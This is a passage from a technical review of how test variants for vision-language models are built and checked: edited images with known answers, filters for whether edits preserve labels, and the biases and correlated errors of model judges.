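where M is the score from one of the text-only models. If g is usually positive, a model can do well by picking the caption with the higher score. They therefore dropped items until every gap was balanced by an equal and opposite one. If the true caption scored about 0.2 higher in 300 items and about 0.2 lower in 100, they would keep 100 of each. The actual procedure balanced the gaps for both models at once. In the final set of 7,512 items, the two models were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

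When researchers fine-tuned CLIP on extra false captions with one replaced word, it scored 94.5% on rule-made false captions of the same kind, compared with 77.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. On SugarCrepe's repaired version of the task, the same training raised accuracy only from 84.8% to 88.3%. Most of the improvement on the rule-made captions therefore probably came from learning to recognise odd captions.

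Balancing the scores guarantees only that these two text-only models can't find the answer. A stronger language model might find other clues in the wording. NaturalBench protects better against this because each question has a different answer for each photograph, so the wording alone can't reveal both.

### Animals with an extra leg

Testers can also edit an image with a well-known answer so that this answer becomes wrong. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Vision Language Models are Biased* to test whether VLMs count what is in an image or repeat what they know about its subject. For example, they added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and a fifth leg to a puma.

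To make the animal images, the researchers had o4-mini list 100 well-known animals. Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one in a realistic style and then added a leg. They looked through the results and kept one clear image per animal, which left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five.

This check was necessary because image generators can have the same bias as the models under test. When the researchers asked Gemini for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. If such an image had stayed in the test with an expected answer of five, a model that correctly counted four rings would have been marked wrong, and its answer attributed to memory.

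Vo and colleagues also tested whether other people could see the extra legs. They divided 78 participants into groups that saw each image for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. The 16 people who had two seconds counted the legs correctly in 93.75% of the edited images. This is good evidence that the animal edits worked, but it doesn't cover the logos, which the researchers reviewed themselves.

A program drew the images for the other five of the seven tasks. It added stars or stripes to flags, removed or replaced chess pieces, added or removed rows on game boards, altered optical illusions to reverse the correct answer, and broke the pattern in one cell of a grid.

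Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, made no mistakes on a set of unedited images. On the edited animals, they counted the legs correctly only 2.12% of the time, and 94% of their answers gave the animal's usual number of legs. Their average accuracy over all seven tasks was 17.05%. Vo and colleagues describe this as accuracy on edited images, but the optical illusion score also includes unedited images. Counting only the edited illusions would lower the overall average to about 13%.

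The perfect scores on unedited images don't prove that the models can count, since they could have answered "four" from memory both times. An experiment on a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, helps separate poor vision from reliance on memory. A simple classifier could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy using the output of the model's vision encoder. The full model, given the same information, was right only about half the time and nearly always answered "4".

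Vo and colleagues later tested two newer models. GPT-5 averaged 30.72% overall and got 4.76% on animal legs, while Grok-4 averaged 17.71% and got 2.56%. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. Size was not decisive, since Moondream-2B, a very small model trained to point at the objects it counts, got 74.36% on the animals.

A model could also pass a test like this without counting the legs, because every edited animal has exactly one too many and the model could add one to the usual number. In one experiment, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, but it may have inferred some of the correct answers from the hint. Mixing in unedited animals, without hints, would expose a model that always adds one.

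### From drawings to photographs

Programs can make any number of drawn tests with certain answers, so it matters whether the results also hold for photographs. The scores from Vo and colleagues give a reason for caution:

| Model | Chess pieces (drawn) | Animal legs (photo-like) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.72% | 4.76% |
| o4-mini | 44.10% | 0.18% |
| Moondream-2B | 35.07% | 74.36% |

GPT-5 ranks first on the chessboards and Moondream-2B last, but on the animals Moondream-2B does far better than the other two models. This evidence is indirect, because chess pieces and legs are different things to count, and the animal pictures come from an image generator rather than a camera. LLaVA-OneVision provides a slightly closer comparison, since it had to tell four from five with both drawn rectangles and animal legs. It was right 65.52% of the time on the rectangles and 49.71% on the legs. The subject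 still changed along with the style, and models are strongly biased toward the usual number of legs but have no such bias for rectangles.

Models can also rank differently on simple drawings than on broader benchmarks. GPT-4o did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established benchmarks that included charts, documents and videos, but Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that it did worse on their drawings, scoring 50.23% to Gemini's 58.48%. The drawings revealed a weakness that the benchmarks had missed, but they could not replace the benchmarks.

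A more direct experiment would make the same edit to a drawing and a photograph of the same arrangement, such as three cubes on a table, and ask the same question about both. If a model failed on both, the drawing style would probably not be the cause. A tester could search for weaknesses with thousands of drawn scenes, then have people check a much smaller set of photographs that test the weaknesses found.

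## Do small or filtered edits keep the answer the same?

A program that draws a scene can also compute the answer, but testers who edit existing photographs and sentences usually have no such program. Many make only small edits and assume these can't change the answer. Others allow larger edits and use an automatic filter to discard the ones that seem to change it. Both methods exclude many variants whose answer has changed, but people who check the remaining ones still find some.

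### Adding the oracle to the definition

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that a model gets it wrong. The usual definition has two conditions. If f₁ is the model, x the original input and x′ the altered one, then

f₁(x′) ≠ f₁(x) and Δ(x, x′) < ε.

The first condition requires a different output. The second requires the difference between the inputs, Δ, to stay below a limit, ε. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that neither condition mentions the correct label. They added an oracle, f₂, such as a group of human annotators, and a third condition:

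f₂(x′) = f₂(x).

If the model classified the original input correctly, these conditions together mean that it misclassified the altered one, because its output changed but the correct label didn't. Without the third condition, an altered input whose correct label had changed would count as an adversarial example even if the model classified it correctly.

Wang and colleagues also measured the size of an edit by the features that the oracle uses, rather than by raw pixels. People reading a handwritten digit ignore the background, for example, so changing it makes no difference to them, however many pixels change. This measure is better, but a tester can't easily compute it when the oracle is a person.

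Most of the seven earlier studies reviewed left out the third condition and relied on the size limit. This in effect assumes that two inputs that are close enough have the same correct label with probability 1. But even if every image has some safe distance, the same distance may not be safe for all images. A sloppy 4 that is almost a 9 takes much less alteration to become a 9 than a neat 4 does.

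For some tasks, testers can check the third condition directly. One of the studies altered malicious PDF files to get them past a classifier. Running each altered file in a virtual machine showed whether it was still malicious, so nobody had to guess this from the size of the edit. There is no equivalent check for questions about photographs. Duan and colleagues list three attacks on VLMs (Co-Attack, SGA and VLAttack) that rely on the assumption that edits within their size limits keep the answer the same.

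### Eight steps out of 255

Each pixel in a digital photograph has three colour values between 0 and 255. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, a common limit lets each value change by at most 8. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, consider such changes invisible to people and therefore safe. At a limit of 16, some altered images look untouched, while others start to resemble another class, such as a frog that looks partly like a deer. At 32, the changes are obvious and often change the label a person would give.

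The size of an edit alone is a poor guide to whether it changes an image's meaning. Dimming the lights in a kitchen changes nearly every pixel of a photograph but not the number of mugs on the table. Darkening the middle bar of an 8 on a scoreboard turns it into a 0 by changing very few pixels. Addepalli and colleagues also found that an image's contrast is related to whether a label-changing edit fits within a given size limit. This makes sense because a faint object can be erased with a smaller change.

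A 2020 paper by Tramèr and co-workers describes two kinds of adversarial example. Most attacks are designed to find sensitivity-based examples, in which the model's output changes even though the correct label stays the same. In an invariance-based example, the correct label changes but the model's output doesn't. This is the missed failure that occurs when a model repeats an outdated answer.

Training a model to keep its answer after harmless edits can make it more likely to miss edits that change the correct answer. Developers often train a model to give the original label for every edit within a size limit. If some of those edits change the correct label, the model learns to ignore changes that matter. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues cite the paper by Tramèr and co-workers as evidence that this happens to image classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes (*Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive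 Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, 2020).

Addepalli and colleagues compared four such training methods at limits of 8 and 16. The table shows the accuracy on ordinary, unedited images.

| Training method | Limit of 8 | Limit of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 80.5% | 75.3% |
| AWP | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| PGD-AT | 81.1% | 64.9% |
| FAT | 84.4% | 75.3% |

They attribute the drop to conflicting training examples, such as an image still labeled "frog" that now looks like a deer. That explanation is reasonable, but larger edits would make training harder even if every label stayed correct, so we can't tell from the drop how many labels became wrong.

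A distance measure that matched human perception could replace the pixel limit, but Addepalli and colleagues, again citing Tramèr and co-workers, say that finding one is as hard as building a model that reproduces human labels. A measure that always detected when a frog had become a deer could also be used to sort frogs from deer, which is the task the model under test is supposed to perform.

### Five votes on a volcano

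Dunn and colleagues studied edits that are too large for the usual pixel limits. They used a generative model to create images and adjusted its internal values to change shapes, colours and textures. In one image of a volcano, the adjustments darkened the sky and added an eruption and foreground rocks. A classifier labelled the result a goldfish, although it still clearly shows a volcano.

To find such edits, Dunn and colleagues assumed that small adjustments inside the generator would leave the correct label alone, but for their results they checked the labels with human votes. Five people voted on whether each unedited image belonged to its intended class. If a majority accepted it, those who had voted for it then voted on the edited version. Dunn and colleagues note that a tester could skip the votes and set a maximum edit size instead, but a strict limit would throw out large edits that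 keep the label, and a loose one would let in edits that change it.

People also voted on the unedited images. In a typical experiment, they looked at about 192, and the majority judged that about 53 of them, or 28%, didn't match the intended class. The generator had received an instruction to draw that class and the classifier under test had recognised it, so a tester who trusted the two models would have started with the wrong label for those images. Generators have improved a great deal since 2020, so the rate should be lower now, but agreement between two models still doesn't prove that a label is right.

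### From "amateurish" to "enthusiastic"

Attacks on text also limit their edits. Some restrict the number of words that change, while others convert words or sentences into lists of numbers and require the old and new lists to be close. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.5 million altered texts from twelve attack methods. Each text changed the output of a classifier that judged either whether a text was positive or negative, or whether it was abusive.

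One attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier correctly changed its output from negative to positive. The attack's rule required the new word to be close to the old one, but such rules often treat words as close if they appear in similar contexts, as "amateurish" and "enthusiastic" do when reviewers describe acting.

Asthana and colleagues had people check 5,581 of the altered texts. Five workers rated each one from 1 to 5 for how positive or abusive it was, and the original label counted as preserved if the median rating agreed with it. Overall, 67.6% of the texts kept their label. The figure was about 81% for each of the three abuse datasets, but only 48.3% to 52.4% for the three sentiment datasets.

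The figures varied more by task than by attack method, where they ranged from 61.1% to 73.9%. One likely reason is that an abusive comment often contains several insults and stays abusive if one changes, while the verdict of a short review may depend on a single adjective.

These figures may overstate how often edits reverse a review's meaning. A positive or negative text lost its label if its median rating was exactly 3, so an edit that merely garbled the text could count as changing its label. Workers might also have disagreed with some of the labels before any edit. And every text in the sample had already changed a classifier's output, which makes label changes more common than they would be among edits in general. But testers often count a text as a failure because it changed the classifier's output. In the sentiment datasets, only about half of the texts they would have counted as failures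 kept their label.

An edit is also more likely to preserve a sentence's label than its meaning. "The acting is amateurish" and "The plot is dull" are both negative, but they make different claims. Asthana and colleagues, citing a 2020 re-examination of text attacks by Morris and co-workers, note that stricter checks of meaning often give much lower rates of preservation. The stricter standard is often the relevant one for VLMs because a question can be about any detail of an image or caption.

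### VLTest's three filters

Before testing a model, Duan and colleagues generate both mild and strong edits, then use three filters to discard variants whose answer has probably changed. They set the filter thresholds in a pilot with 20 seeds per task and left those seeds out of the main study.

The text filter uses a natural language inference model, which estimates how likely it is that one sentence follows from another. If t₀ is the original text and t the edited one, the filter keeps the variant if

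min{P(t₀ ⇒ t), P(t ⇒ t₀)} ≥ 0.80.

The filter needs to check whether the original implies the paraphrase and whether the paraphrase implies the original. When a paraphraser shortens "exactly two dogs" to "two dogs", the model might score the first direction 0.97 but the reverse only 0.40, because there could be a third dog. The filter uses the lower score and rejects the variant. If it used only the first score, it would keep the variant.

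The image filter is meant to remove images that the edit has ruined. It uses a version of CLIP to turn the original and edited images into lists of numbers, and keeps the variant if their similarity is at least 0.90. The filter doesn't use the question, so its result for a recoloured car is the same whether the question is about the car's colour or the number of cars.

How well such a comparison works also depends on the network behind it. Addepalli and colleagues found that another similarity measure, LPIPS, could separate edits that kept the human label from edits that changed it when it used a network trained on adversarial examples, but not in its standard version. Duan and colleagues chose their network to avoid sharing a vision encoder with the models they tested. A filter that shared one might have the same blind spots as the model.

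The third filter uses a score for how well the image and text fit together, called alignment. Its rule depends on the task:

| Seed | Keep the variant if its alignment score is |
|---|---|
| Caption that matches the image | at least 95% of the seed's score |
| Caption that doesn't match | at most 0.05 above the seed's score |
| True statement about two images | at least 95% of the seed's score |
| False statement, or a question | (no rule) |

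For example, if a matching pair scores 0.30, a variant must score at least 0.285. If a non-matching pair scores 0.10, a variant can score no more than 0.15, since a larger rise might mean the caption has begun to match.

The alignment score is no use for open questions because they aren't true or false. "What colour is the car?" fits a photograph of a red car as well as one of a blue car, so the score can stay the same while the answer changes.

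False statements are difficult for a different reason. The non-matching captions in VLTest come from unrelated photographs, so their scores start low, and a rise suggests that an edit has made them match. A false statement in the visual reasoning task is usually about things in the pictures, so its score may already be high and hardly rise when an edit makes it true. Many of these statements also compare two images, but the filter scores them against only the edited one.

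### What happens to 100 paraphrases

Duan and colleagues tested the filters on random samples of variants. The table shows what the text filter does to 100 typical text variants, with counts rounded to whole numbers.

| | Kept by the filter | Removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the seed | 66 | 13 | 79 |
| Changed answer or invalid | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

The filter removes about 77% of the bad variants, raising the share of good ones from 79% to 93%. It also removes 16% of the good variants, which make up nearly half of everything it discards. Some of these losses are unavoidable because the filter is stricter than the task requires. For example, it can reject a caption that is still true and has only become vaguer, because the original caption no longer follows from it.

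The other two filters make similar trade-offs. Precision is the share of kept variants that have the same answer as the seed, and recall is the share of all same-answer variants that the filter keeps.

| Filter | Variants kept | Precision | Recall | Bad variants removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.8% | 93.1% | 83.6% | 77% |
| Image | 82.7% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 72% |
| Alignment | 74.6% | 91.7% | 86.0% | 70% |

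The bad variants that remain affect the results out of proportion to their number. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 3 of the 66 good paraphrases and correctly gives a new answer to 1 of the 5 bad ones. A test that expects the old answer will report four failures, one of them false, although only about 1 in 14 paraphrases was bad.

When each filter was used alone, the text filter raised the share of candidate failures that the judge confirmed from 71.8% to 77.6%, and the image filter raised it to 76.4%. The alignment filter left it almost unchanged at 71.9%, but it could have helped with only two of the three pairings of model and task, because the third was for visual question answering, where it has no rule.

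The precision and recall figures have two weaknesses. First, Duan and colleagues checked the filters against the verdicts of their judge, Llama-4-Maverick, rather than human verdicts. If the judge and the filter both miss a changed answer, the variant counts as a success for the filter. Second, they report one figure for the text filter across all three tasks. One statement can follow from another, but it is less clear what it means for "What is the dog carrying?" to follow from "What does the dog have in its mouth?" The filter may work worse on questions than on captions, and a combined figure would not show this.

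### An entailment filter checked by people

Chen and Besenk (2026) compared a similar text filter with human judgments in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*. They tested small language models that classify film reviews, news articles and software issues. Like the filter in VLTest, theirs takes the lower of the two entailment scores, but it accepts anything above 0.08 instead of 0.80. The two studies used different inference models, so the thresholds aren't directly comparable.

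For 297 variants, the results were as follows:

| | Filter accepted | Filter rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People said the label was the same | 179 | 66 |
| People said it had changed | 10 | 42 |

(The published table swaps the 10 and the 66, but its percentages are correct only with the numbers in this order.) Of the variants that the filter accepted, 94.7% had kept their label, as had 61% of those it rejected. The filter removed 81% of the bad variants and 27% of the good ones. It was about as good as VLTest's text filter at catching bad variants but removed more good ones.

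Chen and Besenk consider this caution appropriate because they would rather lose good tests than report false failures. That works for a tester who wants a list of real failures, but it makes failure rates harder to interpret. In one experiment, deleting an influential word from film reviews changed a model's output in 17.57% of cases, and only 1.71% remained after the entailment filter and a fluency check. Chen and Besenk conclude that many of the apparent failures were invalid. Many probably were, but most of the variants the entailment filter rejected had kept their label, so some of the discarded failures were probably real.

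They also chose the threshold questionably, by plotting how many failures survived at each setting and picking a bend in the curve. The bend shows where the number of failures drops, but not where labels begin to change. They acknowledge that choosing thresholds from the results could bias those results. A tester could instead have people label a small sample of variants and choose the threshold that best separates the good ones from the bad.

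In one of the paper's own examples, a loose threshold lets through an edit that changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The original is clearly positive, but the new version could easily count as negative. The inference model gave the pair a score of 0.65, far above the threshold of 0.08. A threshold of 0.80 would have rejected the edit, but the score is also too high, since nothing in the original sentence implies that the perspective is terrible.

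### Realistic inputs and correct labels

An edited input can look natural even though its correct answer has changed. Changing a red car to blue can leave a photograph realistic, but it changes the answer to "What color is the car?" An edit can also make an input look strange without affecting the answer, such as a purple sky in a photograph when the question is how many mugs are on a table. Testers need to check realism and the answer separately, but some tools check only one.

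Chen and Besenk asked people whether each kind of edit kept the label and whether the result was fluent. The table shows both rates for each kind of edit.

| Edit | Label kept | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Language model weakens or removes a word | 89.8% | 95.5% |
| Language model works in a distracting word | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Program deletes a word | 73.7% | 43.5% |
| Program adds a word at the start | 81.1% | 42.1% |
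| Program adds a word at random | 81.0% | 21.7% |

Adding a word at random kept the label slightly more often than having a language model add one, but only about a fifth of the random additions were fluent. A tester who judged the edits by fluency alone would have concluded that random additions preserved labels far less often than they did.

Researchers disagree about whether an unnatural input makes a fair test. Chen and Besenk reject unnatural text because the odd grammar alone may make a model fail. Dunn and colleagues argue that an image doesn't have to look like a photograph. If people can clearly tell what it shows and the model can't, the model has a weakness. Both positions are defensible because they concern which failures matter. If an unnatural input has a clear answer, a wrong output is still wrong, even if the tester decides such inputs are too rare to worry about.

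Most research on checking generated images concerns image-only classifiers, and Duan and colleagues describe several examples. Dola and colleagues (2021) used a generative model to discard test images that were too unlike the training data. Riccio and Tonella (2023) studied when and why test generators produce invalid inputs. Maryam and colleagues compared generative models as sources of test images in 2025, and in 2026 introduced DeepNaqqal, a validator designed to agree with human judgments about whether an input is valid. Duan and colleagues conclude from this work that both validity and the share of labels preserved vary between generators, so a rate measured for one generator can't be assumed to hold for another.

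These methods only partly solve the problem for VLMs. A validator that compares images with training data would have no basis for rejecting a realistic blue car, even if the reference answer is "red". It might reject a five-legged puma, although the answer to "How many legs does this animal have?" is clear. According to Duan and colleagues, DeepNaqqal predicts whether an input is valid but doesn't address the expected answer, which no validator can determine for a VLM without the question.

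### Editors that change too much or too little

Many image editors now accept instructions in plain language, such as "Put on a pair of glasses for the dog". In *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested how well such edits work for making test images. They applied each edit to 50 original images and had two PhD students, from a group of 20, score the results from 0 to 5 on three points: whether the editor followed the instruction, whether it left everything else alone, and whether the whole image looked valid.

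InstP2P changes an image directly from the instruction. For the other editors, a model such as LLaVA or GPT-4V first describes how the edited image should look, and an image generator then draws it. The last row of the table shows an older method built specifically to change the weather in street scenes.

| Edit | Editor | Followed instruction | Left the rest alone | Looked valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
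| Put glasses on a dog | InstP2P | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Change the background to a library | GPT-4V | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Rotate by 180 degrees | LLaVA | 0.0 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Add snow to a street scene | InstP2P | 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Add snow to a street scene | Older weather method | 4.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

InstP2P got nearly perfect scores for preserving the street scenes and keeping them valid, but only because it hardly ever added snow. If a model gives the same answer for such an image, the tester may conclude that the model handles snow well, even though the image contained none. The older method did add snow, but it changed so much else that the answer to "How many cars are parked on the street?" might have changed too.

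Even the score for leaving the rest of the image alone doesn't measure whether the answer stays the same, because the students weren't judging the images against a particular question. An editor could redraw every leaf on a tree without affecting the answer to a question about a dog, or alter one digit on a number plate and change the answer to a question about the plate. These editors are two years old, and newer ones probably follow instructions much better. A tester still has to compare the whole image with the original, because an editor that redraws an image can change parts nobody asked it to.

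This side effect can occur without any deliberate edit. Rebuilding a photograph with the VQGAN changed the expected answer for 2% to 6% of seeds, according to the judge Duan and colleagues used. A tester who didn't exclude these seeds would start with some wrong expected answers, even if every later edit were harmless.

The figure is approximate because the judge makes mistakes at a similar rate. When people checked 90 rebuilt seeds, they disagreed with the judge about four of them, or 4.4%. The rate would probably also differ for other photographs. VLTest shrinks each image to 256 × 256 pixels, which can make small print unreadable, and Duan and colleagues warn that results may differ for very detailed or text-heavy images.

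Rebuilding a photograph can also change the model's output when the correct answer stays the same. Among the seeds that Duan and colleagues kept, the model's outputs for the original and rebuilt photographs differed in 4% to 9% of cases. They kept a seed only if the model was right about the rebuilt version. In the two tasks with only two possible labels, a different output therefore means that the model was wrong about the original and right about the blurrier copy. The full effect on outputs is probably larger, because the figures exclude seeds where rebuilding made the model go wrong.

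If a tester compared an edited image with the original photograph, any change in output could come from the edit, the rebuilding or both. Duan and colleagues avoid this by starting every comparison from the rebuilt photograph, even when they edit only the text. Any damage from the rebuilding is then present both before and after the edit.

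## Can another model decide the expected answer, and who checks it?

Even after filtering, VLTest's main configuration left 148,314 candidate failures to check. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than 1,200 hours. Duan and colleagues therefore relied on their judge, Llama-4-Maverick, and had people check samples of its verdicts.

Using another model to decide the expected answer can look circular, because that model has to interpret the same edited images and sentences as the model under test and may make the same mistakes.

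### Judges that share the model's mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models give the same wrong answer. One of their datasets contained 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random.

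Suppose a tester has no labels and uses a judge model's answers as the expected answers. On 1,000 questions, the model under test gets 600 right, the judge gets 800 right, and both are wrong on 150. They give the same wrong answer on 90 of those 150 (60%), and the model gets credit for each. On another 50 questions the model is right and the judge is wrong, so the model loses credit. The model therefore scores 640 instead of 600. If the wrong answers had matched only by chance, the model would have gained credit on 50 questions and lost it on 50, leaving its score at the correct 600.

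Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real judges, which overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, and underrated more accurate ones.

When the judge mislabels an edited input, the effect on the test depends on whether the model under test makes the same mistake. Suppose an edit slightly warms the colours of a photograph, and people still call the car in it red. The model under test answers "orange", which is wrong. If the judge also labels the car orange, the test will treat the edit as having changed the correct answer and will miss the failure.

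Suppose an edit gives a puma a fifth leg, and the model correctly answers "5". If the judge overlooks the extra leg, as most of the VLMs that Vo and colleagues tested did, it will decide that the answer is still 4 and wrongly confirm a failure. The judge's mistakes therefore tend to hide real failures when the model under test makes the same mistakes, and to create false failures when it doesn't. False failures should become more common as the models under test become better than the judge, which in VLTest dates from 2025.

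### Is it easier to check a known answer?

VLTest's judge doesn't have to answer the edited question from scratch, because it is given the seed and the seed's answer. Suppose the question is how many people in a crowd are wearing hats, and the answer was 7 before the edit. The judge only has to check whether a hat has appeared or disappeared, rather than find every hat.

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Seeing Isn't Believing* on whether a known answer helps. They collected good answers to 600 questions about images, then had a Gemini model insert errors, such as changing "a red car is parked" to "a blue car is parked". Human annotators sorted the altered answers into real errors, harmless changes, and errors too obvious or nonsensical to be useful. Four VLMs then judged the answers: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a large Qwen3.5 model.

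When the judges scored each answer by itself, 32% to 44% of the real errors made no difference to the score. When they had the original answer as a reference, they still gave a perfect score to between 15% and 22% of the answers with errors. The reference seems to have cut the share of missed errors by about half.

The harmless changes make this result less impressive. The table shows how often each kind of change affected the verdict, across the four judges.

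| Method | Real errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| Score the answer alone | 56% to 68% | 50% to 57% |
| Score it against a reference | 78% to 85% | 74% to 83% |
| Choose between the original and altered answers | 77% to 87% | 82% to 87% |

When given a reference, the judges marked down more errors, but they also marked down most of the harmless changes. They seem to have become stricter about any difference from the reference without getting much better at telling which differences mattered. Such a judge would often report that an answer had changed when it hadn't. The comparison is a little unfair because the harmless changes began as attempts to plant an error, and some may have been borderline.

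Edited images were harder to judge. Khan and colleagues also planted errors in generated pictures, such as an extra object or a shadow pointing towards the light. The judges missed 46% to 55% of these errors when they scored the picture alone and 22% to 30% when they had the original picture. Violations of physics and common sense were the hardest to detect. When the judges scored text answers alone, the hardest mistakes to detect included those about which objects were present, what they looked like and where they were. Most VQA questions are about these properties.

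VLTest gives its judge a narrower task than rating how good an answer is, so the judge may do better. A direct test would give one judge the same variants twice, once with the seed's answer and once without it, and compare both sets of verdicts with human verdicts. Duan and colleagues don't report such a test.

### References that the judge doesn't believe

A known answer helps only if the model judging the response uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told text-only judges to grade by the reference they were given. For example, if the reference for "Which gas do plants absorb?" was changed to "helium", the judge should accept "helium" and reject "carbon dioxide".

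GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge on a set of science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 50%. Llama 3.3 70B, which is older than VLTest's judge and comes from the same developer, fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, so a large drop isn't inevitable, but larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones in the same family.

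The judges' own beliefs seem to be the cause. A judge's accuracy hardly changed when the new reference was a wrong answer that it had given itself. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

Ignoring the reference can help a tester when the seed label is wrong, as with the parsley labelled as broccoli. Ideally, the judge would report the conflict, but VLTest's judge has no verdict for a wrong seed label.

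References can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that text judges without a reference tend to accept wrong answers, while judges that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers missing from them. Judges do much better with a full list of correct answers. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a text judge with such a list agreed with human grades on 98.0% of questions with one answer, 99.3% of questions with several, and 100% of ambiguous questions. For visual question answering, VLTest's judge has only the annotators' most common answers, not a full list.

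### How VLTest's judge reaches a verdict

In VLTest's doughnut example, the original question is "What color are the donuts?" and the reference answer is "brown". One edit shifts the shading, another rewords the question as "Which color do these donuts have?", and the model under test answers "yellow". The judge handles such a case in two calls.

1. In the first call, the judge receives the seed, the reference answer and the variant. It returns "preserved" if the variant is valid and has the same expected answer, "changed" if the expected answer is different, "invalid" if the variant makes no sense as an input, or "abstain". It doesn't see the model's output.
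2. In the second call, it receives the same material and the output, "yellow". It returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain".

VLTest confirms a failure only if the first verdict is "preserved" and the second is "incorrect". If the model had answered "chocolate brown", the second verdict should be "correct", even though the reference list has only "brown". The judge's input doesn't identify the method that generated the variant, so its verdicts can't favour any method.

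### Why the output stays hidden at first

If the judge saw "yellow" while deciding whether "brown" was still right, the output could influence its decision. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found that a judge may prefer an answer that it would not give itself. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park, but the name isn't visible in the image. One answer correctly states this, while another gives an invented name and claims that it is carved on a bench. The judge recognised that the name wasn't visible when asked the question directly, but preferred the invented name when comparing the two answers.

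Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias, a preference for fuller answers even when they are wrong. They split pairs of answers by whether people preferred the more informative one. On one benchmark, four judges were 41 to 60 percentage points less accurate when people preferred the less informative answer. The gap shrank but remained large when the answers were made equal in length. VLTest's outputs are labels or short phrases, so this bias should matter less there, but a confident wrong output could still make an edit look more drastic than it is.

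They also ran the judges without the image. GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark fell only from 66.45% to 65.46%, and the other judges' results also changed little. The judges may still have used the image when they had it, because people often prefer an answer for reasons that are visible in the text. A tester could check this in VLTest by hiding the edited image from the judge and counting how many verdicts stay the same. If a judge gave the same verdicts without seeing the edit, those verdicts would be worthless for image variants.

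Separate calls also prevent the judge from grading the output first and then choosing an expected answer to fit. Zou and colleagues use a similar order in their remedy, where the judge corrects the candidate answers against the image before comparing them with the corrected version. This raised accuracy by up to 9.8%. The approach works less well if the judge is wrong at the first step. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), text judges answered each question before grading, and those that answered wrongly used their answer as the reference and penalised answers that could be right.

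### A judge from another family

VLTest tests no models from the same family as its judge. One reason for this precaution is that judges may favour their own outputs. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions an average score of 0.80, while GPT-4o gave them 0.69. But Gemini might score captions higher in general, so the difference alone doesn't prove that it favoured its own.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. Twelve VLMs each captioned 4,500 photographs, and each model then scored all the captions. The researchers adjusted the scores for how generous each judge was and for how well each model's captions did with all the judges. After this, all twelve still favoured their own captions, with or without human captions for reference. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions from other LLaVA models. The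 adjusted scores measure preference relative to the spread among judges, so they don't show how many points a model gains from grading itself.

The evidence on whether text-only judges favour models from their own families is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges gave such models higher scores but that Llama and Mistral judges didn't. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of this favouritism.

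A judge from another family can still make the same mistakes as the model under test. In the data from Kim and colleagues, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than two otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, as the rate was about 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation above average. A stronger judge may therefore make fewer mistakes, but those it does make are more likely to match the mistakes of a strong model under test.

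A second judge may not be independent of the first, even if it is a different kind of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built for grading and found that both made many of the same errors. This remained true with each vendor's higher-tier models.

### Ten judges that count as three and a half

Another option is to ask several judges and take a vote. This helps most if they make independent mistakes. If n judges have the same accuracy and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, they carry as much information as

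n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten text judges. The formula gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, which matches the figure they report. Adding more judges of the same kind would help only up to a point, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 4.8.

They also used the judges' votes to compare the quality of different systems. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only because the analysis treated the judges' errors as independent.

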